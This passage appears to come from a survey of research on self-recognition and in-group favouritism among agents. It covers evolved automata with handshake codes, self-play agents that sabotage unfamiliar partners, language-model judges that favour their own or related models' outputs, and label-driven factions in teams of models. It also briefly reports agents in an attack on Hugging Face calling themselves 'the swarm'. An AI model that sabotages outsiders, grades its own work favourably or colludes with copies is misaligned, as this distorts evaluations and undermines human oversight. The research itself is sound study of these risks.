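Some strategies recover from mistakes by themselves, but a shibboleth machine that enters War can never leave it. *Finite Automata in Undiscounted Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Romero, 2011) gives the example of Pavlov, the win-stay, lose-shift strategy introduced earlier. If one of two Pavlov players defects by mistake, it gets 5 points and defects again. Its partner gets 0 and switches to defection. Both then get 1 point, so both switch back to cooperation.

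Whether cooperation recovers after an error can depend on the kind of error. Ioannou (2011), in a draft of *Coevolution Of Finite Automata With Errors*, gives the example of Contrite Tit-for-Tat. After defecting by mistake, it keeps cooperating while its partner retaliates, which ends the dispute. If it misreads its partner's cooperation as defection, it retaliates but treats that retaliation as justified, so it does not keep cooperating when its partner punishes it.

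In Miller's early study of evolving automata, errors affected only the reports of a partner's moves. Ioannou and Nompelis (2009) also included implementation errors and found that cooperative automata became less likely to evolve as errors became more frequent.

Ioannou (2013) then looked for the point at which cooperation breaks down. He evolved populations of 30 automata with up to eight states each, enough for the six-move machine described here. They played 200-round games with the usual payoffs against each other and their own twins. In each of 500 generations, the 20 best automata survived, and mutated copies of successful ones filled the other ten places. He ran 30 simulations at each error rate.

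With error rates of 0 or 1 percent, the winners were diverse, and all of them responded to their partner's moves. At higher error rates, Always Defect won more and more of the simulations. The table shows the error rate at which it won half of them.

| Errors | Rate at which Always Defect wins half the time |
|---|---|
| In moves and in perception | 2% |
| In perception only | between 3.8% and 3.9% |
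| In moves only | 5.3% |

Perception errors do more harm because Always Defect defects whatever its partner does, so these errors can't change its behaviour. It also gains when a cooperative partner mistakes its defection for cooperation.

The thresholds are specific to this procedure. Ioannou used a 4 percent chance of mutation for each element of an automaton's description, and found that doubling or tripling that chance strongly favoured Always Defect. His results don't show whether machines with a code evolved, because he sorted the winners into Always Defect, Always Cooperate and "other", and "other" could include such machines.

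They do suggest that noise is bad for codes. As errors became more frequent, the automata used fewer states, and a code needs roughly one state per move. The automata also answered defection with defection more often and cooperation with cooperation less often. This partly supports DeDeo's idea that selection can favour intolerance, but mistakes in play caused the change, and the process ended with automata that defected against everyone from the first move.

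## Private signals in agents trained together

Neural networks that learn a game as a team also develop signals that outsiders can't read, even though they don't have to compete for places in a population, as strategies with evolved codes do.

Agents are usually trained together through self-play reinforcement learning. One network controls both players over a very large number of games, and training adjusts it to make moves that led to high scores more likely. In chess or Go, the network faces an opponent that keeps exposing its weaknesses, but in a cooperative game its partner shares its habits, so training doesn't prepare it for partners with different ones. Researchers check for this by comparing an agent's score with its training partner (its self-play score) to its score with agents trained separately (its cross-play score).

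### How a hint acquires a private meaning

The standard test is Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see their partner's cards but not their own, and together they build five stacks, one for each colour, in order of rank. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one or use up a hint token to point out all the partner's cards of one colour or rank. Playing a wrong card loses one of the team's three lives.

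*Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* (Cui, Lupu and colleagues, 2023) describes how a move can acquire a meaning by chance. Early in training, an agent may happen to make a certain move more often when its partner has a playable card. If the partner responds by playing that card, both score, and training strengthens both habits. After many games, the move means "play that card", although nothing in the rules connects the two. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a "blue" hint that tells the partner to play the leftmost card. A training run that starts from different random values may give the same hint another meaning.

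Both players in Hanabi always receive the same score, so nobody gains by mimicking such a convention. In this respect, Hanabi is closer to Robson's coordination game than to the Prisoner's Dilemma.

In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) measured how much these conventions matter. They trained twelve agents with each of four methods, varying the random seed and the network design, then paired agents trained by the same method.

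| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With an extra task, predicting which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Agents trained by the standard method played nearly perfectly with copies of themselves but were almost useless with each other. In one pair, one agent hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", and the other took that hint to mean "play your second card".

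### Removing the arbitrary choices

Hu and colleagues explain other-play with a simple game. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. A match on any of nine identical levers earns 1 point, and a match on the tenth earns 0.9. An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine and earns 1 point with its own copy, but two separately trained agents choose the same lever only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. They would earn 0.9 if both chose the tenth lever.

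Other-play trains agents to choose the distinctive tenth lever by randomly relabelling the identical levers for each player. A habit such as "always pull lever 3" then stops producing matches, while the tenth lever remains recognisable. The colours in Hanabi are interchangeable, so other-play shuffles them separately for each player, which prevents a "blue" hint from acquiring its own meaning. But conventions that treat all colours alike can survive. One agent trained with other-play used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

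Hu and colleagues also had 20 members of a board game club play with two agents. The players averaged 15.75 points with an other-play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 points with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, so agents of one design can play well together and still be poor partners for people.

A stricter method, off-belief learning, trains an agent to interpret earlier moves as if a random player had made them. At its first level, a hint conveys only the information that the rules attach to it. In three-player Hanabi, *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that these agents score 20.52 points with their own copies (self-play) and 20.41 with agents trained separately by the same method (cross-play). Other-play agents score 23.98 and 17.36. Off-belief learning therefore scores about three and a half points lower in self-play,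 but its score barely drops in cross-play.

In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) got similar agreement from a standard training method by increasing the reward that agents receive during training for keeping their choices random. After training, each agent takes its most probable move. They prove, for an idealised version of the method, that a large enough reward for randomness leads every run to the same strategy, wherever it starts. In Hanabi, agents from different runs cooperated almost as well as agents from the same run, and better than agents from different runs of any earlier specialised method.

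### From ignorance to sabotage

The strangers in these experiments are excluded by accident, because they don't know a convention, and the effect can be severe. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, trained an agent in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and serve soup in a small kitchen. The agent scored 240 in self-play but only 4.6 with a partner trained to expose its weaknesses. It scored so low because it expected the cooks to pass each other clockwise and the partner moved anticlockwise, though either direction works if both cooks use it.

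In learned exclusion, an agent detects a stranger and then makes moves that would lower the score under any convention. A low cross-play score can come from either kind of exclusion, so researchers have to look at the moves to tell which one occurred.

Self-play alone does not reward sabotage. Researchers introduced that incentive when they tried to produce varied training partners by rewarding each new agent for scoring well with itself and badly with the agents they already had. In a baseline that Cui and colleagues tested, an agent played three quarters of its training games with itself and one quarter with a given earlier agent, and every point scored with the earlier agent counted as negative.

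Suppose such an agent scores 24 with itself and 12 with the earlier agent. Its average reward is 0.75 × 24 − 0.25 × 12, or 15. If it ruins every game with the earlier agent, so that those games score 0, its reward rises to 18. To do this without harming its games with itself, it has to distinguish the two partners. A signal that lets it do so is worth using as long as it lowers the self-play score by less than 4 points.

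*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) illustrates the result with an example from the cooking game Overcooked. One cook puts a plate down in an odd place. A cook trained with it picks the plate up, and the two then work normally. If the plate stays where it is, the first cook sabotages the game.

This is a handshake followed by something like the shibboleth machine's war, but it has a different cause. The machine spreads despite the points it loses through war, and TF1 and TF2 also developed their handshakes without being rewarded for scoring badly themselves. In the cooperative games, the researchers' objective rewarded agents for failing with strangers. These experiments show that training can readily produce a handshake when exclusion is rewarded, but they are not evidence that agents trained only to cooperate will turn against outsiders.

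### Hiding the partner's identity

To detect sabotage in Hanabi, Cui and colleagues counted how often an agent played a card that the hints had already shown to be unplayable. The baseline agents did this one to two times per game on average with the agent they had trained against, and about 1.6 times per game with agents they had not trained with. They scored close to zero with almost every other agent. Training had rewarded them for failing with only one other agent, but it had never rewarded them for cooperating with any of the rest, so they could earn the reward by using a test that only their own copies passed.

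The remedy, which Cui and colleagues call ADVERSITY, keeps the earlier moves from revealing whether points will count as positive or negative. Each turn of a training game works as follows:

1. The agent chooses a move.
2. The program picks a partner for this turn. With probability λ, it is the earlier agent, and otherwise it is the agent itself.
3. The program deals imaginary hidden cards that fit the game so far. If it picked the earlier agent, it assumes that this agent made all the previous moves. Otherwise, it assumes that a previous version of the new agent made them.
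4. It tries out the move in this imaginary game and lets the chosen partner reply. The points count as negative if the partner is the earlier agent and as positive if it is the new one.
5. The real game continues with the move from step 1, and the program picks a partner again on the next turn.

Any sequence of moves can now lead to either kind of reward, so the agent can no longer infer from a failed handshake that sabotage will be rewarded. The agent goes through seven levels of training. At the first level, it interprets earlier moves as random, as in off-belief learning, and each later level relies on the one before. λ starts at one quarter and falls to zero, so the last levels train the agent only for good play.

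The table gives the range of average results for agents trained to differ from four earlier agents.

| | Baseline | ADVERSITY |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play score | 23.8–23.9 | 23.9–24.2 |
| Score with the earlier agent | 0.0 | 1.9–9.1 |
| Score between separate runs of the same training | 0.6–6.2 | 8.3–24.1 |
| Knowingly unplayable cards per game | 1.1–2.4 | 0.05–0.10 |

The remaining unplayable cards are about as frequent as in ordinary games between two off-belief agents, so they are probably mistakes or gambles. The method did not always remove arbitrary conventions, as the low end of the third row shows. It also takes a lot of computing and works only in games with turns and hidden information.

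Sarkar and colleagues needed a remedy for games in which players can see everything, so they used mixed-play, part of a training method called CoMeDi. The program picks a random moment in a training game. Until then, it chooses each move at random from either self-play or cross-play, and none of these moves count towards training. From that moment on, the agent plays with its own partner and earns positive points. The agent may therefore have to cooperate from a position that looks like a failed handshake.

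The researchers tested this in Balance Beam, a game where two players on a line of five places move at the same time and score by landing on the same place. Stepping off the line ends the game with a large penalty, so no sensible convention includes it. They trained a second agent to differ from the first and varied the weight of mixed-play.

| Weight of mixed-play | Self-play score (best 2.0) | Cross-play games with a step off the line | Cross-play games with a perfect score |
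|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.62 | 16% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 1.81 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 1.90 | 0% | 24% |

Without mixed-play, the agent also scored worse with its own partner, presumably because of signalling. Too much mixed-play made the second agent resemble the first, which defeated the purpose of training it.

The partners' behaviour also affected agents that later trained with them. In Overcooked, 25 people averaged 3.68 points with an agent whose partners had trained with mixed-play, 2.48 with one whose partners had trained without it, and 2.08 with an agent trained by plain self-play.

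### Sabotage without a handshake

Mixed-play does not always work. Lauffer and colleagues trained agents with CoMeDi in a small Overcooked kitchen. The agents scored 220 in self-play but only 2 in cross-play. When paired with each other, they stood in front of the plate dispenser so that their partner couldn't finish a dish.

Lauffer and colleagues argue that hiding the partner's identity can't fully solve the problem, because agents can sometimes sabotage a partner without identifying it. In one of their examples, one player chooses a row, the other chooses a column, and both receive the number in that cell.

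| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Suppose one team plays A and C and another plays B and E. Each team earns 1 point, and players from different teams earn 0 together. If the first team replaces C with D, it earns 0.9, but its column player now earns −1 with a partner from the other team. The switch lowers the self-play total by 0.1 and the cross-play total by 1, so it is worthwhile whenever lowering cross-play by a point counts for more than a tenth of a point of self-play. The players move only once and at the same time, so they cannot exchange a private signal before choosing.

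D is a bad choice whatever the partner does, since C always scores more. Lauffer and colleagues' remedy, rational policy gradient, uses this fact. Each agent trains almost entirely to score well with a special partner, the manipulator, and never receives a reward for failure. The manipulator adjusts its play to steer the agent towards conventions that clash with those of other agents. An agent trained this way should learn only moves that are the best reply to some partner, which rules out D.

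In the small kitchen, the resulting agents scored 240 in both self-play and cross-play. The kitchen evidently allows few incompatible conventions, so CoMeDi's low cross-play score came from sabotage. The new method takes about three times as long to train as the version without manipulators, and Lauffer and colleagues have not proved that it always produces such best replies.

### Partners trained in other ways

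Most of the progress concerns strangers given the same kind of training. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) varied the code that implements other-play to imitate the work of independent teams. In Yokai, another cooperative game, agents averaged 4.85 points with partners from a different version of the code and 4.89 with partners from the same version. However, one team wrote all the versions, and the researchers had discarded half of them because they performed poorly in self-play.

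Yokai also shows a limit of the method that worked so well in Hanabi. When Forkel and colleagues rewarded randomness enough to make all training runs agree, the resulting agents played extremely badly.

*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports that agents trained by most earlier methods score much lower in Overcooked when their partners were trained by a different method. The paper's own method trains agents with partners that have learned to avoid certain situations, and those agents' scores fell much less.

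Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) report in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* that cooperation with people remains unsolved even in Hanabi, although the best self-play methods average 24.61 points. They built a test with artificial partners that imitate human players, based on more than 147,000 games from one website. Players there share a set of conventions, so a high score would show that an agent can work with that community, but not necessarily with people who learned the game elsewhere.

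Sabotage is also hard to detect in an unfamiliar game. Playing an unplayable card or stepping off a beam is a clear sign of sabotage only because the rules make those moves bad under every convention. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that they have no measure that works for games in general.

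## Language models and agents of their own kind

Agents that train together by self-play build up a private convention over many games. Copies of a large language model, a neural network that generates text by predicting the next word, write alike from the start because they are running instances of the same network. They can still behave differently if their instructions differ.

If a language model could recognise its own style, its copies could use ordinary prose to identify and favour each other. The model would have to distinguish its own output from other text and treat the writer better as a result. Favouritism doesn't always depend on such recognition. A model may favour text like its own without identifying the writer, or favour a partner only because its instructions call that partner a copy.

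### Recognising its own text

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 pairs of summaries of the same news article, one written by the model itself and the other by a different model or a person. GPT-4 identified its own 73.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Llama 2 could tell its summaries from human ones, but not from those of other models. When GPT-4 saw a single summary and was asked whether it had written it, it almost always said no, even when it had.

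Newer models did badly on a harder version of the task. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) showed ten models texts of about 100 and 500 words, one at a time, and had them judge whether they had written each one. Only a tenth of the texts were the model's own, so a model that always said no would have scored 90 percent. The models averaged 82.1 percent on short texts and 72.3 percent on long ones. When they had to choose the author from a list of all ten models, they were right 10 to 11 percent of the time, which is about chance.

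For the long texts, however, 97.7 percent of the models' guesses named a GPT or Claude model, although those families had written only 40 percent of the texts. The models' written reasoning often associated these families with high-quality text. GPT-5 once ruled out GPT-5 as the author because it supposedly hadn't been released yet.

In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the disagreement to how researchers ask the question. They tested up to 21 models and found that the models usually recognised their own text more accurately when they had two texts to compare than when they had one. Accuracy also depended on the kind of text and on whether the prompt presented the text as outside material or as the model's own earlier reply.

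Models also tended to claim whichever text they judged to be better. St. Amand and colleagues measured each model's strength by its rating on Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. In the easiest format, accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for every 100 points by which the model's rating exceeded the other author's. Strong models therefore seemed to recognise their own text when the other author was weak, but weak models often claimed text written by strong ones. Such a test would be a poor shibboleth, because any sufficiently good writer could pass it.

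Text quality explained only part of the models' success at recognising their own writing. The researchers estimated how well each model would do against an author with the same rating. In the easiest format, the estimate was above 50 percent for 21 of the 23 tested versions, and by a statistically clear margin for 17 of them. In the hardest format, where a single text appeared as the model's own earlier reply, every estimate was within 5 points of chance. The study did not control for the texts' length or correctness, which may account for some of the remaining success.

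A model may also react to its own text without naming the author. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) measured how uncertain five models were about the next word (their entropy). Each was less uncertain when processing its own answers than when processing any other model's. The effect was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and largest in those with about 70 billion. But a model that predicts a text more confidently does not necessarily treat the text's author any better.

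### A shared taste for machine-written text

*AI-AI Bias* (2024), a preprint by Laurito and colleagues published in PNAS in 2025, tested whether language models favour text written by models. Each of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films had one description by a person and one by each of five models. The same five models then chose between the human version and a machine-written one. They chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77 to 95 percent of the time, while human judges did so 36 percent of the time. Laurito and colleagues warn that such a preference could put people at a disadvantage if models make economic decisions.

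*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed the experiment's public data to test whether each model also preferred its own text to that of other models. Models chose their own product descriptions over human ones 78.8 percent of the time, and chose another model's descriptions over human ones 77.5 percent of the time. Across all three kinds of text, the advantage for a model's own writing was 1.9 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero. The experiment would have had a 97 percent chance of detecting an advantage of 5 points.

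Żatuchin declares a competing interest because he runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, but anyone can repeat his calculation from the public counts. The five models all date from 2024 or earlier. At least in these models, the preference extends to machine-written text in general, so it would not help a model tell its copies from other models.

Stronger evidence of favouritism comes from using models to grade answers, a common way to compare AI systems. Favouritism is hard to measure in this setting because a good model's answers may deserve their high marks. To account for this, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared the rank a model gave its own answer to a medical question with the rank other models gave the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the others did. The judges also favoured answers from related models by about the same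 amount, so this preference was not specific to copies either.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style. Ten models each picked 20 of 200 ready-made story elements, 30 times over. The models then rated all the selections on seven-point scales without knowing who had made them. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average marks, but two judges gave nearly every selection the same few marks. When Chae and colleagues left these two out and allowed for differences in quality and strictness, the advantage was 0.003 points, compared with 0.18 points with all ten judges.

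A simple program could identify which model had made a selection 50.7 percent of the time, against 10 percent by chance. The selections therefore contained a signal that the judges could have used to favour their own work, but there was little sign that they did. The medical answers also contained wording and opinions, which may be why favouritism appeared there.

### Does recognition cause the preference?

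To test whether self-recognition makes models prefer their own summaries, Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise them, using up to 500 articles. This raised recognition above 90 percent. The better a model recognised its summaries, the more it preferred them. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, showed the same relationship. The researchers acknowledge that this correlation doesn't prove recognition causes the preference.

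In a more telling test, St. Amand and colleagues trained models to claim another model's text as their own. GPT-OSS 20B, trained to claim the text of Qwen 3.0 30B, then ranked Qwen's answers an average of 1.14 places higher than before. Qwen, trained to claim the text of a larger GPT-OSS model, ranked that model's answers 0.33 places higher. Both models' preferences shifted towards the text they had learned to claim, even though the training had not rewarded them for ranking it higher.

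Training models to recognise their own text had a less uniform effect. After the most effective version, GPT-OSS ranked its own answers 0.76 places higher than before, and Qwen ranked its own 0.45 places higher. Llama 3.1 8B ranked its own answers lower after five of the seven kinds of training. The experiments show that recognition can produce favouritism after training, but they do not show that recognition explains the favouritism of ordinary models.

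Other work on ordinary models suggests that recognition plays some part. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that judges favoured their own outputs much more when they identified those outputs as their own, especially in programming tasks. This pattern could still reflect the tendency to claim good work, since a model that overrates an answer may be more likely to call it its own.

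*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) tested ways to hide from language-model judges which answers they had written. Replacing words with synonyms made judges favour their own answers less, which suggests they were relying on word choice. The researchers then had the judge rewrite the competing answer in its own words so that both would have the same style. The judge became better at identifying its own answer and favoured it more. The paper attributes this to the judge still agreeing with the opinion in its original answer. Two copies that share a mistaken belief may therefore approve of each other's answers without recognising a common author.

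Researchers can also bypass recognition by telling the judge who wrote a text. Chae and colleagues labelled selections either as the judge's own or as another language model's. Selections labelled as the judge's own received an average mark of about 4.9, and those labelled as another model's about 4.5, whoever had actually made them. All ten judges gave higher marks under the "own" label. Panickssery and colleagues had found a similar effect with swapped labels for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, but in only one of their two sets of articles. In the medical study, revealing which model had written each answer reduced the favouritism by about 8 percent. The effect of a label evidently depends on its wording or on the task, and these studies don't show which.

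### Playing against "yourself"

A few researchers have studied what models do when they believe their partner in a game is a copy. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, used a 20-round public goods game. In each round, a player receives 10 points and decides how many to put into a common pot. The program multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally. With two players, each point in the pot returns 0.8 points to the player who gave it, so giving lowers that player's score for the round. But if both players give everything, each earns 16 points per round instead of the 10 they would earn if neither gave anything.

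GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3. The instructions told each model either that it was playing another AI agent or, falsely, that it was playing itself. They also told it to serve the common good or to maximise its own points, or gave it only the rules. The table shows how much the false claim changed average contributions per round when both players had the same goal. The second wording came from a follow-up experiment.

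| Model | Common good, first wording | Common good, second wording | Own points, first wording | Own points, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | −0.5 | +3.0 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | −0.3 | +3.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +0.4 | +2.0 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 | −2.8 | −0.1 | +2.6 | −0.6 |

In the first experiment, models with selfish instructions gave more to a supposed copy, and models with cooperative instructions gave less. Only the selfish models' behaviour fits the philosophical argument for cooperating with a replica. Long and Teplica suggest that the cooperative models may have been wary of defection.

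Most of the effect disappeared in the second experiment. Long and Teplica reworded the instructions, stopped asking for reasons, and no longer reminded the models in every round whom they were playing. They made these changes together, so it is unclear which one mattered.

In a third experiment, four real copies of one model played together. When told that the other players were copies, Claude Sonnet 4 gave up to about 2.5 points more per round under cooperative instructions. Llama 4 also gave more under cooperative instructions but less under selfish ones, and GPT-4o showed no statistically clear change. The players in the comparison games were real copies too, so the experiment again measured the effect of telling a model that it was playing with copies, not whether it could recognise a copy by its play.

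### Group labels in teams of models

Experiments published in 2026 use more agents and give them group labels, much like the tags in evolutionary models. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) formed teams of 9, 12 or 25 agents from three to five families of freely available models. In one game, at least three quarters of the agents had to vote for the same leader. In another, they had to agree repeatedly on which agent to remove. Each agent sent messages to two others in each round, and the team succeeded or failed as a whole.

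Some teams saw each agent's true model family, some saw shuffled family names and some saw no labels. The researchers clustered agents that tended to adopt each other's votes, then scored how closely the clusters matched the labels, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

| | Leader election | Removal game |
|---|---|---|
| No labels, compared with true families | 0.02–0.08 | 0.02–0.08 |
| True labels | 0.24–0.53 | 0.55–0.76 |
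| Shuffled labels | 0.18–0.35 | 0.55–0.69 |

The teams split along the labels even when the labels were false or when neutral colours replaced the family names. In the strictly cooperative tasks, labelled teams needed an average of 30 percent more rounds and succeeded 81 percent of the time instead of 96 percent. Part of the explanation may be that neither game had a right answer. Agents need some reason to choose a candidate and can use the label, but agents with different labels then converge on different candidates.

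*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested 12 freely available models on questions that have a right answer. Each model was shown seven other agents giving the same wrong answer, and the study counted how often it switched to that answer. Labels divided the agents into AI and human, into model families, or into arbitrary blue and green groups. The table averages the results across these three kinds of label.

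| The seven other agents | Model answers directly | Model reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| No group labels | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Same group as the model | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Other group | 7.6% | 5.6% |

When models answered directly, distrust of the other group had a larger effect than trust in their own. The meaningless colours produced the most distrust, lowering the rate to 4.2 percent. The exception was human answers, which models followed about as often as unlabelled ones. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training may have taught models to defer to people.

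The model adopted the majority's wrong answer 21.4 percent of the time when the majority belonged to its own group and a single dissenter from the other group gave the correct answer. This was more often than with no dissenter. A dissenter from the majority's group made almost no difference.

In *Truth or Tribe* (2026), Lei, Wang and colleagues used a personality description as the group cue instead of a label. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B each played a character, answered a question and then read the answers of two other characters, one similar to their own and one different. Even when both answers were wrong, the models adopted the similar character's answer more often. This preference grew as the characters became less alike and nearly disappeared when the researchers hid the descriptions. Telling the models to ignore identity and judge only the logic also reduced it. Because any model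 can play a similar character, the preference does not require the other agent to be a copy.

### When favouritism has a price

Agents in the label experiments above lose no points by agreeing with their group, so those experiments leave out what an agent gives up by helping, which matters so much in the tag models. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) tested how much this loss matters with 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models. Eight agents in two arbitrary groups played ten rounds in which each divided points between a member of its own group and an outsider. Afterwards, each agent made a series of separate decisions, some with a record of those rounds and some without.

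The agent had to give away all 10 points in one version and could keep some in the other. The first two columns of figures show how many more points the label alone led an agent to give its own group than the other group. The last column shows how much a record of the earlier rounds added to that difference.

| Model | Label, giving is free | Label, agent can keep points | Added by history, agent can keep points |
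|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 7.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.2 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

Among the 12 OpenAI models with a clear label effect, the median effect fell from about 6 points to about 2 once agents could keep points. History then mattered more, and it also affected how agents treated strangers with a familiar label.

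Chen next replaced the real history with invented ones. Favouritism nearly vanished when the invented history showed both groups sharing equally. When it showed members of the agent's own group favouring the other group, all 15 OpenAI models did the same. Chen concludes that the agents conform to what they have seen their group do. A shibboleth machine differs because its rule for strangers doesn't depend on how other machines have treated them.

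These results make the label effects that Del Giudice and colleagues found look less general. In their games, an agent could side with its group without giving up anything of its own, although the whole team could fail. Chen's experiment suggests that labels might matter less if taking sides lowered an agent's score. The teams in Del Giudice's games also interacted over many rounds, so agents may have reacted to how others voted as well as to the labels.

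Findings on reasoning also differ. Reasoning removed most of the group effects in the experiments of Soffer and colleagues, but the agents of Del Giudice and colleagues split into factions even though they reasoned before they acted. One possible reason is that reasoning can lead a model to a correct answer only if one exists, and there was no correct choice of leader in the second study.

GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, the newest models in Chen's study, split points evenly in almost every case, so findings from the smaller or older models in the other experiments may not apply to them. But even GPT-6 Astra responded strongly to an invented history of divided groups, so whether it splits points evenly depends on what it has seen. In weaker models, small changes in wording could remove the history effect. For GPT-4.1 mini, the effect fell from 3.8 points to about zero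 when Chen put the instructions in plain prose.

### What a label in the prompt can show

The label experiments don't show how a recognition signal could arise by selection, because the researcher writes the label into the instructions and no agent has offspring. In the evolutionary models, selection acts on inherited tags. A language model that favours the blue group may be reproducing what its training text contains about human groups. The experiments do measure how models react to labels, which could matter wherever models from several companies work together.

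A label in the prompt does not protect against mimics either. Agents in the shuffled teams followed false family names almost as readily as true ones, so any agent that could choose its own label could join a group.

The teams without labels come closer to testing recognition. Their agents exchanged free-form messages whose style could have revealed their model family, but the voting clusters were almost unrelated to the true families. The agents may not have detected the differences in style, or may have detected them but had no reason to act on them.

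Agents can also cooperate on a large scale without any such test. Soffer and colleagues point to the attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents called themselves "the swarm" and pressed one another hard to conform. Del Giudice and colleagues note that about 700 of some 1,200 agents, all started independently, organised themselves on a shared message board. If only these agents used the board, they would not have needed to tell copies from strangers, so the incident is not evidence of a shibboleth.

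### Strategies written by language models

Selection can produce a handshake among language-model agents, or among strategies they write, only if the population changes over generations. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to report a handshake in such a population, though handshakes did emerge in the small automata that Knight and colleagues trained.

A few studies come close to the right set-up. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), researchers told models to be aggressive, cooperative or neutral and had them write strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in ordinary language. The researchers then turned the strategies into Python programs, ran a tournament and let the more successful attitudes spread. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) extends this work to newer models from several companies. It describes the earlier result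 as a bias towards cooperation in both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Games in the 2025 tournament lasted 1,000 rounds. With the usual payoffs, two copies that opened with the handshake C D D C D C would each score only 6 points less than the 3,000 they would get by always cooperating. In some matches, however, each move had a 10 percent chance of being reversed, so two copies would get through those six rounds without an error only 28 percent of the time.

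The way selection works may be a greater obstacle. If selection only changes how common the three attitudes are, it can spread a handshake that a model has already written but can't build one step by step. To build one, the strategies themselves would have to change between generations, for example by having a model revise the most successful ones.

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) instead let models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic choose each move themselves, in seven tournaments that also included classic strategies. In the main experiments, each round had a 10 or 25 percent chance of being the last, so games averaged ten or four rounds. That leaves little time to recover the points lost while playing a long code. One tournament kept adding a player that moved at random, which supplies new opponents but doesn't alter the models' own strategies.

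The absence of reported handshakes is therefore weak evidence that language models can't develop them. Researchers could look for handshakes in written strategies the same way they do in evolved automata, by changing a partner's opening moves. Finding a handshake would not show that it had evolved, since published strategies such as Collective Strategy contain handshakes and may be in a model's training data. Researchers would also have to show that the handshake was absent from the first generation and spread because the strategies that used it scored better.

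## Cooperating with agents that are not copies

An agent benefits from recognising a copy because a copy will return its cooperation. If the agent could find out directly whether its partner will cooperate, it wouldn't matter whether the partner was a copy. Researchers have tried several ways to let agents find this out, which differ mainly in how much each agent can learn about the other.

### Programs that read each other

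In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player submits a program, and each program reads the other's source code before choosing a move. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could score more by submitting a different one. In Tennenholtz's example, summarised in *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018), a program cooperates if its partner is an exact copy and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, each earns 3 points with the usual payoffs. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched earns at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even in a single round.

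*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) points out that others had found the same program before Tennenholtz. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues call it CliqueBot and object that it cooperates only with programs whose text is identical to its own. If one player renames a variable or adds a comment, two programs that behave identically will defect against each other. A list of acceptable partners would help a little, but someone would have to write it in advance.

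In an evolving population, CliqueBot's comparison would exclude every mimic, but also any offspring with a copying error, even if the error had no effect on behaviour. By contrast, the automaton with the code C D D C D C can change in ten of its 24 entries without its copies detecting the difference.

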